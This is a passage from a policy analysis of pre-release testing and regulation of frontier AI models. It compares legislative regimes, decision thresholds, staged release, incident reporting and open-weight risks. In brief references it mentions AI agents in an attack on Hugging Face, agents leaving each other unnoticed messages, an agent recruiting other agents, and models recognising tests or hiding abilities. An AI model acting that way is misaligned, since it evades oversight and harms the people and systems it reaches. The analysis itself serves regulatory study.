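Anthropic's position may have changed since then. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that includes independent safety tests and government authority to block models judged unsafe. It also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using powerful new models to develop their successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The outline sounds considerably stricter than the draft, though the difference may shrink once "unsafe" is defined.

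Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators have also negotiated a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Support for overriding state laws may now be hard to win, since none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would displace stronger state laws.

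Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes it takes to get most bills past a filibuster. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. Trump has objected to anything that might hold back the industry. A compulsory testing law is more likely than it was a year ago, but it would probably need either his signature or many Republican votes.

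### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Who tests | What a bad result triggers | If testing is late or inconclusive | What a pass permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | The developer; the AI Office or its experts can too | The Commission can require fixes, or restrict or withdraw the model | Sales continue unless the Commission acts | Nothing new; developers need no pass |
| State laws (California in force; New York from January 2027; Illinois audits from 2028) | The developer; private auditors in Illinois | Disclosure, with penalties for breaking the rules | Release can go ahead | Nothing new |
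| White House accord (voluntary) | The company and an auditor it hires | No compulsory step | Release can go ahead | Nothing new |
| US practice in 2026 | CAISI and the developer, perhaps others | Officials may restrict the model; criteria unpublished | Officials may delay the model | Release, unless officials change their minds |
| American AI Security Act (in committee) | The NSA | The developer generally has to follow the NSA's recommendations | Release allowed if the government misses its deadline | Release, until a substantial modification |
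| MONITOR Act (announced 3 December) | Private organisations | The regulator can refuse a licence | Presumably no release without a licence | Release |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced; under revision) | Private organisations under federal licence | Recommended fixes; an emergency order in extreme cases | Release can apparently go ahead without an emergency order | No separate release licence |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary can block release | Depends on standards not yet written | Internal use or release, depending on the stage |
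| Anthropic's draft (private) | Private evaluators | The Commerce Department can ask a judge to halt the model | Release can go ahead without a court order | No separate release licence |

The MONITOR Act gives the greatest protection against a slow or uncertain evaluator, because a developer without a licence can't release its model. It is also the easiest to abuse or run badly. If an underfunded regulator takes a year to approve models, people lose a year of useful products, including ones that find and repair software flaws. The American AI Security Act protects developers from that kind of delay, but it provides less safety the more often the NSA runs out of time.

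### When a test misses something

Suppose again that 1,000 models include 200 dangerous ones, and that a review flags 80% of the dangerous models and passes 90% of the acceptable ones. If every review finishes, 5.3% of the models that pass are dangerous. Now suppose the NSA misses the deadline on a random quarter of the models, and developers release them all. Those 250 include 50 dangerous models. The completed reviews pass another 30 dangerous models and 540 acceptable ones. Of the 820 models released, 80 are dangerous, or 9.8%, which is nearly double the share when every review finishes, even though the test is just as accurate.

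The NSA would be most likely to run out of time on models with new or puzzling abilities, where careful testing matters most. Sixty days is enough to run many existing tests, but AISI and its partner needed five months to build the Zero Energy range. If a model solves all of the NSA's existing tests, the agency could hardly build a harder one before the deadline. It could still recommend precautions on time without settling whether the model was dangerous, which might be the best use of the bill's deadline if the agency is willing to admit its uncertainty.

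A missed danger can also come to light after release even if the model hasn't changed. Naptime's software, for example, made GPT-4 Turbo far better at exploiting flaws. The American AI Security Act calls for a new review after a substantial modification, and an outsider's discovery of a better method wouldn't obviously count as one. The Commission, by contrast, can evaluate a model already on the market if it suspects a systemic risk. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act doesn't depend on a modification either.

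Models that companies use only internally are harder to regulate. A test tied to release would not have covered the in-house model that led the Hugging Face attack. The SAFE AI Act would cover internal deployment, and evaluators working inside OpenAI might have noticed in May that agents were leaving each other messages. But they might not have understood why the messages mattered, just as OpenAI's staff noticed them and did not.

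A bill's definitions can easily leave out the case that worries lawmakers, as Lieu's own AI Kill Switch Act does. He introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model.

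The FRONTIER Act has a smaller gap of the same kind. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the regulator may raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models below the threshold, the regulator couldn't cover them unless Congress changed the law.

Even if evaluators find a danger, they may not be able to prove enough to stop a model. GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy is some of the strongest evidence any government evaluator has published. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that this ability created a foreseeable, near-term risk of a billion-dollar attack. OpenAI's lawyers could use AISI's own caveats to argue that the test was easier than a real attack, and they might well win.

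Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could act on the same evidence after deciding that the model seemed unacceptably dangerous. The FRONTIER Act may be closer to this standard than the word "imminent" suggests, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. On a plain reading, that could include a danger that exists now even if nobody is about to exploit it, though a court might read it more narrowly.

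Anthropic's requirement for a court order is a reasonable response to how officials handled Mythos and Fable. A judge would at least make the government state its reasons. But because the threshold is also so high, evaluators would need a level of certainty that their tests rarely provide. A lower threshold for a short suspension, with a judge reviewing it soon afterwards, would keep much of the protection for developers and let the government act on worrying but incomplete findings.

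Private evaluators face a similar problem if nobody has to respond to the dangers they report. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to lead responsible-AI work at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Gottheimer objects instead that outside organisations lack the staff and security clearances to replace government reviews.

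The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives private verifiers an unusually direct reason not to miss dangers. The regulator would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable precautions. The verifier could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

This should make verifiers more careful, but it may also make them defensive. A verifier that recommends 50 corrections has some protection if one later proves important, even if the other 49 are unnecessary, while a verifier that recommends none has no such protection. Developers might then learn to ignore long lists of recommendations, including the one that mattered. The rule also punishes only the misses that are discovered, and it wouldn't apply to the NSA, which could pass a dangerous model under the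 American AI Security Act without losing its role.

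## How much evidence a regulator should require before release

A regulator with the power to block a model still has to decide how sure to be before using it. The answer depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. Let C be the cost of holding back an acceptable model, L the cost of releasing a dangerous one, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. On average, releasing the model costs pL and holding it costs (1 − p)C. Holding is therefore cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

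p > C / (C + L)

Manufacturers can use the same formula to decide whether to approve a production process, according to *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026). Kaur derives an equivalent rule for AI tests.

Suppose holding back an acceptable model causes a loss of C and releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of 50C. The regulator should then hold any model with more than a 1/51 chance, or about 2%, of being dangerous. In the earlier example, 760 models passed the test and 40 of them were dangerous, so a model that passed still had a 5.3% chance of being dangerous. Releasing all 760 would cause a loss of 40 × 50C, or 2,000C, while holding them all would cause a loss of 720C. A regulator who followed the rule would hold every model whatever the test found, so there would be no point in running the test.

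A more sensitive test would change that. With 20% of models dangerous and a specificity of 90%, a pass justifies release only if the test catches about 93% of dangerous models. The requirement rises quickly with L:

| Cost of releasing a dangerous model (L) | Hold if the probability of danger exceeds | Sensitivity needed for a pass to justify release |
|---|---|---|
| 5C | 16.7% | 28% |
| 20C | 4.8% | 82% |
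| 50C | 2.0% | 93% |
| 100C | 1.0% | 96% |
| 1,000C | 0.1% | 99.6% |

Evaluators would struggle to show that they meet the higher figures. To show a sensitivity of at least 93% with 95% confidence, they would have to catch 42 known dangerous models in a row. For 99.6%, they would need about 750, far more than anyone has.

Rare failures raise the same difficulty. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable, and who treats a wrongful release as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Kaur assumes that an acceptable model fails half as often as a dangerous one. If a dangerous model fails on 1% of prompts, the regulator needs to see 915 prompts without a failure before approving release. If it fails on 0.01%, the regulator needs 92,097, which Kaur considers beyond existing practice.

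### When nobody knows the cost of a mistake

L is an average over what might happen after release, including the possibility that nothing does. Suppose that delaying an acceptable model costs $200 million in lost benefits (C), and that releasing a dangerous one has a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. L is then $10 billion, or 50C. If the chance of disaster is only 1%, L is 5C, and the threshold rises from 2% to nearly 17%. A model with a remaining risk of 5.3% should therefore be held if the chance is 10% and released if it is 1%. Nobody has good evidence on which figure is more accurate.

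*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that a complete model of the possible harms is extremely difficult to build, and recommends starting with a limited number of scenarios. Regulators could also set limits by capability, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes as an imperfect proxy for risk but easier to evaluate. Setting such a limit still requires a judgement about costs. Anyone who decides that a model is too dangerous once it completes half of a set of attacks has made that judgement implicitly.

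A regulator often doesn't need an exact figure. If the remaining risk is 5.3%, the decision depends only on whether L is more or less than 18C. Most people would put L above 18C for a model that might help a novice start a pandemic, and below it for one that might help vandals deface websites.

Some losses are irreversible, but a regulator can't reasonably treat them as infinitely bad. The threshold would then be zero, and no model could ever be released, even though holding a model back can also do permanent harm. For example, the model might have found the flaw that attackers later used against a hospital.

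Irreversibility is a better argument for waiting when more evidence is coming. A regulator who holds a model today can release it next month, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Suppose another month of testing would cost a tenth of C for each acceptable model and catch half of the 40 dangerous ones that passed. The delay would cost 72C and save 1,000C. If the evaluators learned nothing from the extra month, the 72C would be wasted. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) asks assessors to weigh the severity of an error, whether it can be reversed, and the alternatives. It also notes that action can be justified before assessors have settled on a single explanation of the evidence.

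### A margin below the danger level

Factories often reject parts that measure just inside the permitted limits, because the measurement might be slightly wrong. Similarly, if a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 50% of a set of attacks, a regulator might require precautions at 30%. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* treats such margins as rough approximations to the cost-based rule.

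Before developers put a model on the market, the EU's Code of Practice requires them to quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps and limitations in their evaluations, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

A safety margin works only if evaluators know roughly how wrong they could be. Barnett and Thiergart point out that precautions must go beyond the abilities testers have seen, but nobody can be certain how far. A 20-point margin would have covered the average gains from larger budgets or repeated submissions in AISI's study, but not the 66 points that Naptime's software added to GPT-4 Turbo's score.

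The margin also has to allow for progress before the next test, and some scores don't help predict it. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, so no margin on that rate could have helped. Counting the steps each model completed might have been more useful.

### Treating "cannot rule out" as reached

OpenAI took a different approach to Astra's hacking ability. On 6 August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then moved risky work into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the weights, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring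 the model's reasoning wherever Astra worked as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's own framework required it to slow development until the safeguards were ready.

Firmer evidence came later. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, the model also took control of a computer through a hardened browser. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.

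So OpenAI began taking precautions 25 days before it was confident they were necessary. It released the model two days after confirming the danger, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called significantly strengthened protections. Reaching the threshold determined the conditions of the release but did not prevent it.

Anthropic set a precedent in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse without having determined that the model needed them. The company could remove or adjust the protections later if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

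This made sense partly because the precautions cost much less than withholding the model, so a suspicion too weak to justify a ban could still justify extra monitoring. If the precautions cost a tenth as much and were fully effective, the threshold for requiring them would fall from 2% to 0.2%.

The approach still depends on evaluators suspecting the right models. If a model hides an ability, or has one that nobody thought to test, nobody has a reason to take extra care. For example, OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical, so the stricter requirements for Critical models never applied to it.

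"Cannot rule out" is also vague. Taken literally, it covers almost any capability of any advanced model, so somebody has to decide which doubts are serious. OpenAI made that decision itself and gave no probability. A regulator could instead ask evaluators to estimate the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, and require precautions above a stated level. The estimate would be rough, but outsiders could compare it with later results.

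The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies a similar default to methods. Developers who sign it should use methods that are at least state of the art unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk.

### Making the developer prove its case

The cost-based rule also helps settle who should have the burden of proof. Suppose the threshold is a 2% probability that the model is dangerous. If 20% of similar models are dangerous, an inconclusive test leaves the probability far above the threshold, and the regulator should hold the model until the developer produces better evidence. If only 0.5% are dangerous, an inconclusive test doesn't justify a hold, and the regulator should have to find evidence that does.

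Developers can present a structured safety argument, often called a safety case. For example, a developer might claim that its model won't help an amateur make a pathogen. It might argue that the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge, that filters would block most dangerous answers, and that monitoring would catch a persistent user before they got far. The developer would supply evidence for each step, and the regulator would look for the weakest step.

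Evaluators now have to notice when evidence doesn't support a claim, instead of finding the danger themselves. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes that developers provide evidence of a model's capabilities and known limitations, with independent assessors involved when the consequences are severe or the assumptions are contested. According to the paper, a completed checklist doesn't establish that the evidence supports the decision.

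Kaur suggests that if evaluators could calculate the most confidence each piece of evidence can contribute, they could reject any argument that claims more than the pieces provide together. Kaur doubts that this would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with expert judgement. That doubt seems justified, particularly when the pieces of evidence share a weakness. For example, a capability test, a filter test and a monitoring test may all look reassuring because the model recognised all three as tests.

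Developers also have an interest in presenting favourable evidence, and hiring an outside assessor doesn't fully solve this. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, has pointed out that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they judge, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Government evaluators don't have that conflict, but they may lack the staff to read every argument closely.

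The point at which the burden of proof shifts to the developer also matters. An earlier version of Anthropic's scaling policy required an "affirmative case" about the risks of misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it. Under an arrangement like this, a developer that wrongly concludes a model is below the threshold misses the danger and is also excused from making the argument that might have exposed it. Requiring the argument for every very large model would avoid this.

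### Stating the assumptions

Test results look more solid than they are when nobody lists the assumptions they depend on. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes requiring developers to publish these assumptions, justify each one, and submit the justifications to outside experts.

For an existing model, they name three assumptions: that evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that the test tasks are good enough stand-ins for the dangerous ones that a model that fails the test would also fail at the real task, and that evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

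AISI's Cooling Tower range shows how the requirement might help with the second of these. Claude Mythos Preview failed there because it got stuck in the office-computing part of the network. A developer who cited that failure as evidence that the model couldn't attack industrial equipment would be assuming that every attacker must get through the office network first. Writing that assumption down makes it easy to see that it could be false, because an attacker might have another way in.

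Predicting that the next model will be safe requires seven further assumptions, including that weaker warning signs always appear before the dangerous ability and that evaluators test often enough to see them. Barnett and Thiergart are again more hopeful about the assumptions concerning human misuse than about those concerning AI systems acting on their own.

If each of the three assumptions about an existing model is 95% likely to hold, and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 86%. The test therefore gives less assurance than its results suggest. The remaining 14% is not the chance that the model is dangerous, because a harmless model can pass a badly designed test.

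The hard part of the proposal is the penalty, which would let regulators halt development if a developer's justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". Barnett and Thiergart also say that many of these assumptions can't be well justified at present, so a strict regulator would probably have to stop much of the work on advanced AI. Someone who thinks the danger is grave may welcome that. Others could adopt the disclosure requirement with a milder penalty. A developer who couldn't justify an assumption would then be barred from citing the test as evidence of safety and would have to rely on something else, such as restricted access.

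This approach also relies on evaluators to recognise bad assumptions, and AISI failed to recognise one in its own setup of Zero Energy.

### Lessons from aircraft and drugs

Regulators of aircraft and drugs already require companies to show that their products are safe before selling them. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a similar system for AI, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model above a large computing threshold. It would have to describe the model, estimate how its abilities would progress, and show that agreed security measures were in place. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. If the finished model met them all, the regulator would issue a permit setting out how the developer could deploy it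 and which precautions must continue.

By 2024, only two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That count excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, which killed 346 people in an aircraft the FAA had certified. *Certified Safe* argues that AI has some of the features that make approval workable. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, development follows fairly standard stages, and companies know far more about their products than the government or the public does.

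Approval works best when a regulator can specify what a safe product must do and test it. Engineers can load a wing until it breaks, but they have no equivalent test that reveals everything a model can do. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that writing a complete set of requirements and finding reliable experiments to test each one are among the main challenges. It also warns that developers might use models internally without permission, and that a computing threshold would be a poor way to separate dangerous models from safe ones. It recommends improving evaluations now so that an approval system might work later.

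AI models also lack the fixed design of an aircraft type, so a regulator would have to decide whether its approval covered the weights, the product built around them, or each new use.

The American drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. In 1962, Congress extended that to 180 days and also began requiring trials of effectiveness. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA at most 60 days for a far less mature kind of test.

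### Duties that don't wait for a finding

Some precautions are worth requiring of every very large model, regardless of its test results. The EU does this by imposing duties on models above a computing threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety and security chapter of the EU's code as a minimum standard of practice.

A precaution can be worth its cost even when the probability of danger is too low to justify holding back the model. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, half the 2% threshold for holding it back. If L is 50C and better security would halve the expected harm, it saves 0.01 × 0.5 × 50C, or 0.25C, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than a quarter as much as holding back the model.

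Duties triggered by a model's scale rely little on evaluators, so less damage follows if evaluators miss a danger. But these duties assume that scale is a reasonable guide to danger. They might not cover a small model trained efficiently on hacking, and they would burden the developer of a large, harmless one.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* goes further and argues that regulation should start before training. Like METR, the think tank worries about theft before release, and adds that competition pushes companies to cut corners. It wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development.

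OpenAI tightened its controls on training after the Hugging Face attack. It paused some training for two weeks and held back one large run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an urgent need for stronger monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training.

The case for controls during training is strongest for security and monitoring. It is weaker for bans on particular kinds of model, because banning a dangerous system before anyone builds it requires forecasting what it will be able to do, and evaluators are poor at that. Isolating training computers from the internet doesn't depend on such a forecast. Done properly, it would probably have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face, whatever anyone had concluded about their abilities.

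### What a strict rule costs

Critics of government review worry most about delay. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (carvao, 2026) quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warning that innovation would "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wanted reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks". Delay is a real drawback and belongs in C, but it isn't always long. Even with the extra precautions, OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing that it might be critically dangerous.

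Political interference is harder to deal with. A regulator who can block any model with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous has a great deal of discretion, because hardly anyone can prove that the true figure is 1% rather than 3%. The Trump administration has shown how this might go wrong. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons, a step a federal judge called "Orwellian". Before Collin Burns was removed from CAISI, White House officials also worried about his past at Anthropic, though he had given up his shares in the company to take the job.

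Even some people who want more oversight have doubts about discretionary testing. According to thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, the policy writer Dean Ball and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that the regime in Executive Order 14409 was probably worse than nothing. Carvao wants Congress to limit reviews to a narrow class of models and named risks, with clear standards, deadlines and a right of appeal. These limits would make it easier for a developer to show that officials had applied the rule unfairly, though they wouldn't remove political pressure.

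Precautions can also obstruct people who defend computer networks. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks largely unrelated to hacking. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Each week that defenders wait, known techniques could have been used to find flaws in their systems. A regulator who counts only the developer's lost sales will therefore set C too low.

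Small companies would find a full safety case harder to afford than OpenAI or Google would. Thresholds based on scale or revenue exempt most of them but could miss a small, dangerous model. Governments could also pay the fixed costs. A range like Zero Energy is slow to build but cheap to run, so a public evaluator could offer small developers tests they could not build themselves.

A stricter rule also produces more false positives. If evaluators in the example of 1,000 models start flagging weaker signs of danger, sensitivity might rise from 80% to 90% while specificity falls from 90% to 60%. They would then release 20 dangerous models instead of 40, and hold back 320 acceptable ones instead of 80. If L is 50C, the total loss from their mistakes falls from 2,080C to 1,320C. If L is only 10C, it rises from 480C to 520C. Even with the stricter test, 4% of the models that pass are dangerous,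 which is double the threshold for an L of 50C. Better elicitation or deeper access would do more good than flagging weaker signs, because it could catch dangerous models without holding back so many acceptable ones.

Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months on AISI's cyber tasks, so the case for holding back a model with dangerous hacking skills also weakens over time. Once attackers can download a model with similar skills, withholding the closed one prevents less harm, while defenders still go without it. A hold is therefore likely to be most useful in its first few months, and the regulator should have to justify it again after that.

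## Rules that limit the harm from a missed risk

Once people are using a dangerous model, the harm it does depends on how often it fails, how much they use it and how long it stays available. As a rough estimate:

harmful events before withdrawal = event rate × uses per day × days needed to detect and respond

The hypothetical model described earlier fails once in a million uses and gets 100 million uses a day. If every failure did harm, it would cause 100 harmful events a day. A developer that took five days to notice the problem and withdraw the model would allow 500 harmful events. If the developer had first released the model only to customers who account for 1% of that use, there would have been 5 in the same period.

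That second figure is too low, because a problem that occurs once a day takes longer to notice than one that occurs 100 times a day. Suppose the developer hears about only one harmful event in 100 and then takes four days to respond. On average, 100 events will have occurred by the time the developer hears about one. At full release, that takes one day, and another 400 events occur during the response, so the total is again 500. In the small release, it takes 100 days, and another four events occur during the response, so the total is 104 rather than 5.

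| Share of harmful events the developer notices | Events before withdrawal, full release | Events before withdrawal, release to 1% of use |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 104 |
| 80% | 401 | 5 |

An 80% share is plausible for some kinds of misuse, since OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 caught about that share of hard hacking examples. Better monitoring prevents 95% of the harm in the small release but only a fifth at full release, because most of the harm then happens while the developer is responding.

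When a harm is as serious as an epidemic, 5 events may be as unacceptable as 500, and nothing a regulator does after release offers much reassurance.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer opens a model to a small group and widens access as evidence accumulates. No rule in force in 2026 seems to require this, although the American executive order lets developers and officials choose the first recipients together. OpenAI does something similar voluntarily. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the company said it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on riskier cyber help and required extra vetting for wider access.

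A stage can end before anyone notices a problem. In the example with one harmful event a day and a 1% chance of noticing each, a 30-day stage has a 74% chance of ending without an alarm. The developer would then open the model to everyone because no one had noticed a problem that month.

How much a regulator can conclude from that clean month depends on the monitoring. Thirty days at 1% of use is 30 million uses. If the developer would have noticed every harmful event and saw none, the rule of three puts the upper limit on their rate at one in 10 million uses. If it would have noticed only 1% of them, the limit is one in 100,000, or 1,000 events a day at full release. A regulator would therefore learn more by asking what share of harmful events the developer would have caught than by fixing the length of the stage.

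The first customers also differ from later ones. If a developer vets companies before giving them access, few of them will be criminals, so an early stage is better at exposing accidents and unprompted misbehaviour than at exposing deliberate misuse.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Developers can monitor activity on their own servers, but they often can't see what happens afterwards. A developer may have a record of a customer's request for some code without knowing that someone later used it to break into a hospital's computers. The companies that build products on a model may see more of the consequences, if they look. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, monitored the AI systems they had in use for accuracy, drift and misuse.

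Those figures cover all kinds of AI, and large developers surely monitor more than a typical small business does. They still matter because people often cite monitoring as the reason a worrying test result won't lead to disaster. AISI made this argument after Zero Energy, saying that a real attacker would have to deal with the developer's safeguards and monitoring as well as the victim's security team. Mathur doubts those barriers would meaningfully stop an attack. In August, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset, according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026).

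Some harms also build up too slowly for a monitor that checks one conversation at a time, because each message may look harmless on its own. Williams and Scurrell give the example of a teenager who becomes dependent on an AI companion over several months.

When a developer finds a problem, reporting it means the victim can repair its systems, other developers can check their own models, and evaluators can work out whether a test should have caught it. The EU and California both require such reports. In the full-release example, a developer that kept its model running until California's reporting deadline would allow 1,500 harmful events under the usual 15-day limit, or 100 under the 24-hour limit for imminent danger. A report doesn't stop any of these events, so the law also has to specify who must act on it.

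A reporting deadline can't make developers notice an incident sooner, and they took weeks to notice some of those in 2026. If the law defines incidents only as cases of serious harm, developers can also keep quiet about near misses like AISI's in July, when a volunteer's refusal stopped the malicious code. Reports of near misses can warn a regulator before anyone gets hurt.

Williams and Scurrell report that documented AI incidents in Stanford University's annual index rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They think these figures are severe undercounts, partly because the legal thresholds for reporting are high and companies have commercial reasons to stay silent. The rise could also reflect wider use of AI or closer attention from journalists, so it is weak evidence that individual models are getting more dangerous.

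A lower threshold would bring in more reports than a small office can read. Somebody would have to pick out the important ones, since one report of an agent that tried to recruit other agents might matter more than 500 reports of wrong answers. Ziosi and her Carnegie Endowment co-authors include sorting incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

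### Retesting and withdrawal

A retesting rule has to apply to both developers, who know when they change a model, and evaluators, who know when they have built a better test. Developers would tell evaluators about each substantial update, and evaluators would retest models still in use when a new method exposed an ability that older tests had missed.

No law in Britain or the United States requires government evaluators to do this. Even under the proposed American AI Security Act, a developer might avoid another review by making ten small changes instead of one substantial modification. Retesting also takes staff away from the next model. The AI Security Institute has tried to reduce the amount of testing needed with optstop, a free tool that it says continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

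If a retest or an incident shows that a closed model is dangerous, its developer can switch it off. A government needs evidence that connects the harm to the model, and the legal power to act. The European Commission has that power, but Britain does not. The United States has used export controls as a substitute.

Withdrawing a model can disrupt the work of people who did nothing wrong. A hospital may have built its scheduling around the model, and a security team may be halfway through using it to repair a network. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study a general version of this problem, in which a regulator learns more about an activity only after it begins, when undoing it is costly. They work out when the regulator should promise in advance never to reopen its decision.

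Such a promise would let companies invest without fearing a reversal. It has some appeal for mergers, because it is hard to split a company that has combined its staff and factories. It would be a bad idea for AI models, because developers can replace software more easily and evaluators keep learning about a model long after its release. A regulator can also make a reversal less disruptive by ordering something short of full withdrawal, such as turning off internet access or returning customers to an earlier version. Officials who can only ban a model or leave it alone will probably wait too long to act.

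### Models that nobody can recall

None of this works for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. With the same failure rate and use as the closed model in the example, an open-weight model would cause 36,500 harmful events in a year. The developer couldn't stop them, and couldn't count them because people run their copies privately.

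Preventing harm therefore depends more on the decision before release. Tests of a model's refusals are of little use, since users can remove the refusals. Evaluators need to know what the model can do after an attacker has trained it further. A developer could also offer the model through its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights. That would reveal accidents and some misuse, but not what people would do once the safeguards were removed.

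Delaying an open-weight release also withholds its benefits. The Decoder points out that open weights let people keep their data private, adapt a model, cut their costs and build on something that no company can change or shut down. A national rule would also fail to cover many important models. The two that AISI compared with closed models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, come from Chinese developers, who don't need British or American approval to publish weights online.

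The time available to prepare is shrinking. AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Help Net Security reports that in December 2026 the NCSC's Peter Haigh used a gap of four to six months to conclude that open models with cyber abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's will probably arrive during 2027. Astra was released in September, so a gap of that length would end between January and March 2027. On AISI's cyber ranges, which resemble Zero Energy more closely than AISI's short tasks do, the gap was about seven months and would end in April.

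These dates are extrapolations, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) does not treat its measured gap as a prediction about future open-weight releases. AISI also regards the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. But an organisation that plans for 2027 loses little if that is a year too early, because most of the recommended defences are worth having anyway.

Haigh advises organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet, repair flaws within hours rather than days, watch continuously for intruders, and replace old systems that nobody can scan or patch. He also wants them to keep tested backups, practise recovering from an attack, and treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh acknowledged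 that none of this advice is new but said it has become more urgent.

Unlike the other measures here, defences work against models that no evaluator has seen, but they are slow to put in place. In late November, a large AI-assisted attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and TRT Haber reported that millions of benefit claimants still couldn't use many of its online services on the fifth day. If a department of that size can't restore its services within four days, many smaller organisations will struggle to repair software flaws within hours, and there is no equivalent of a software patch for a new pathogen.

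### Whether a pass should protect a developer in court

People harmed by a model may sue its developer, which will want to tell the court that the model passed a government test. Developers can reasonably argue that passing should be a defence. They would know in advance what the law expects, instead of learning it from a jury that already knows the outcome, and they would have a reason to volunteer for tests that no law requires. The law firm Pillsbury wrote in 2025 that certification could become "a strategic asset that delivers legal protection and reputational advantage".

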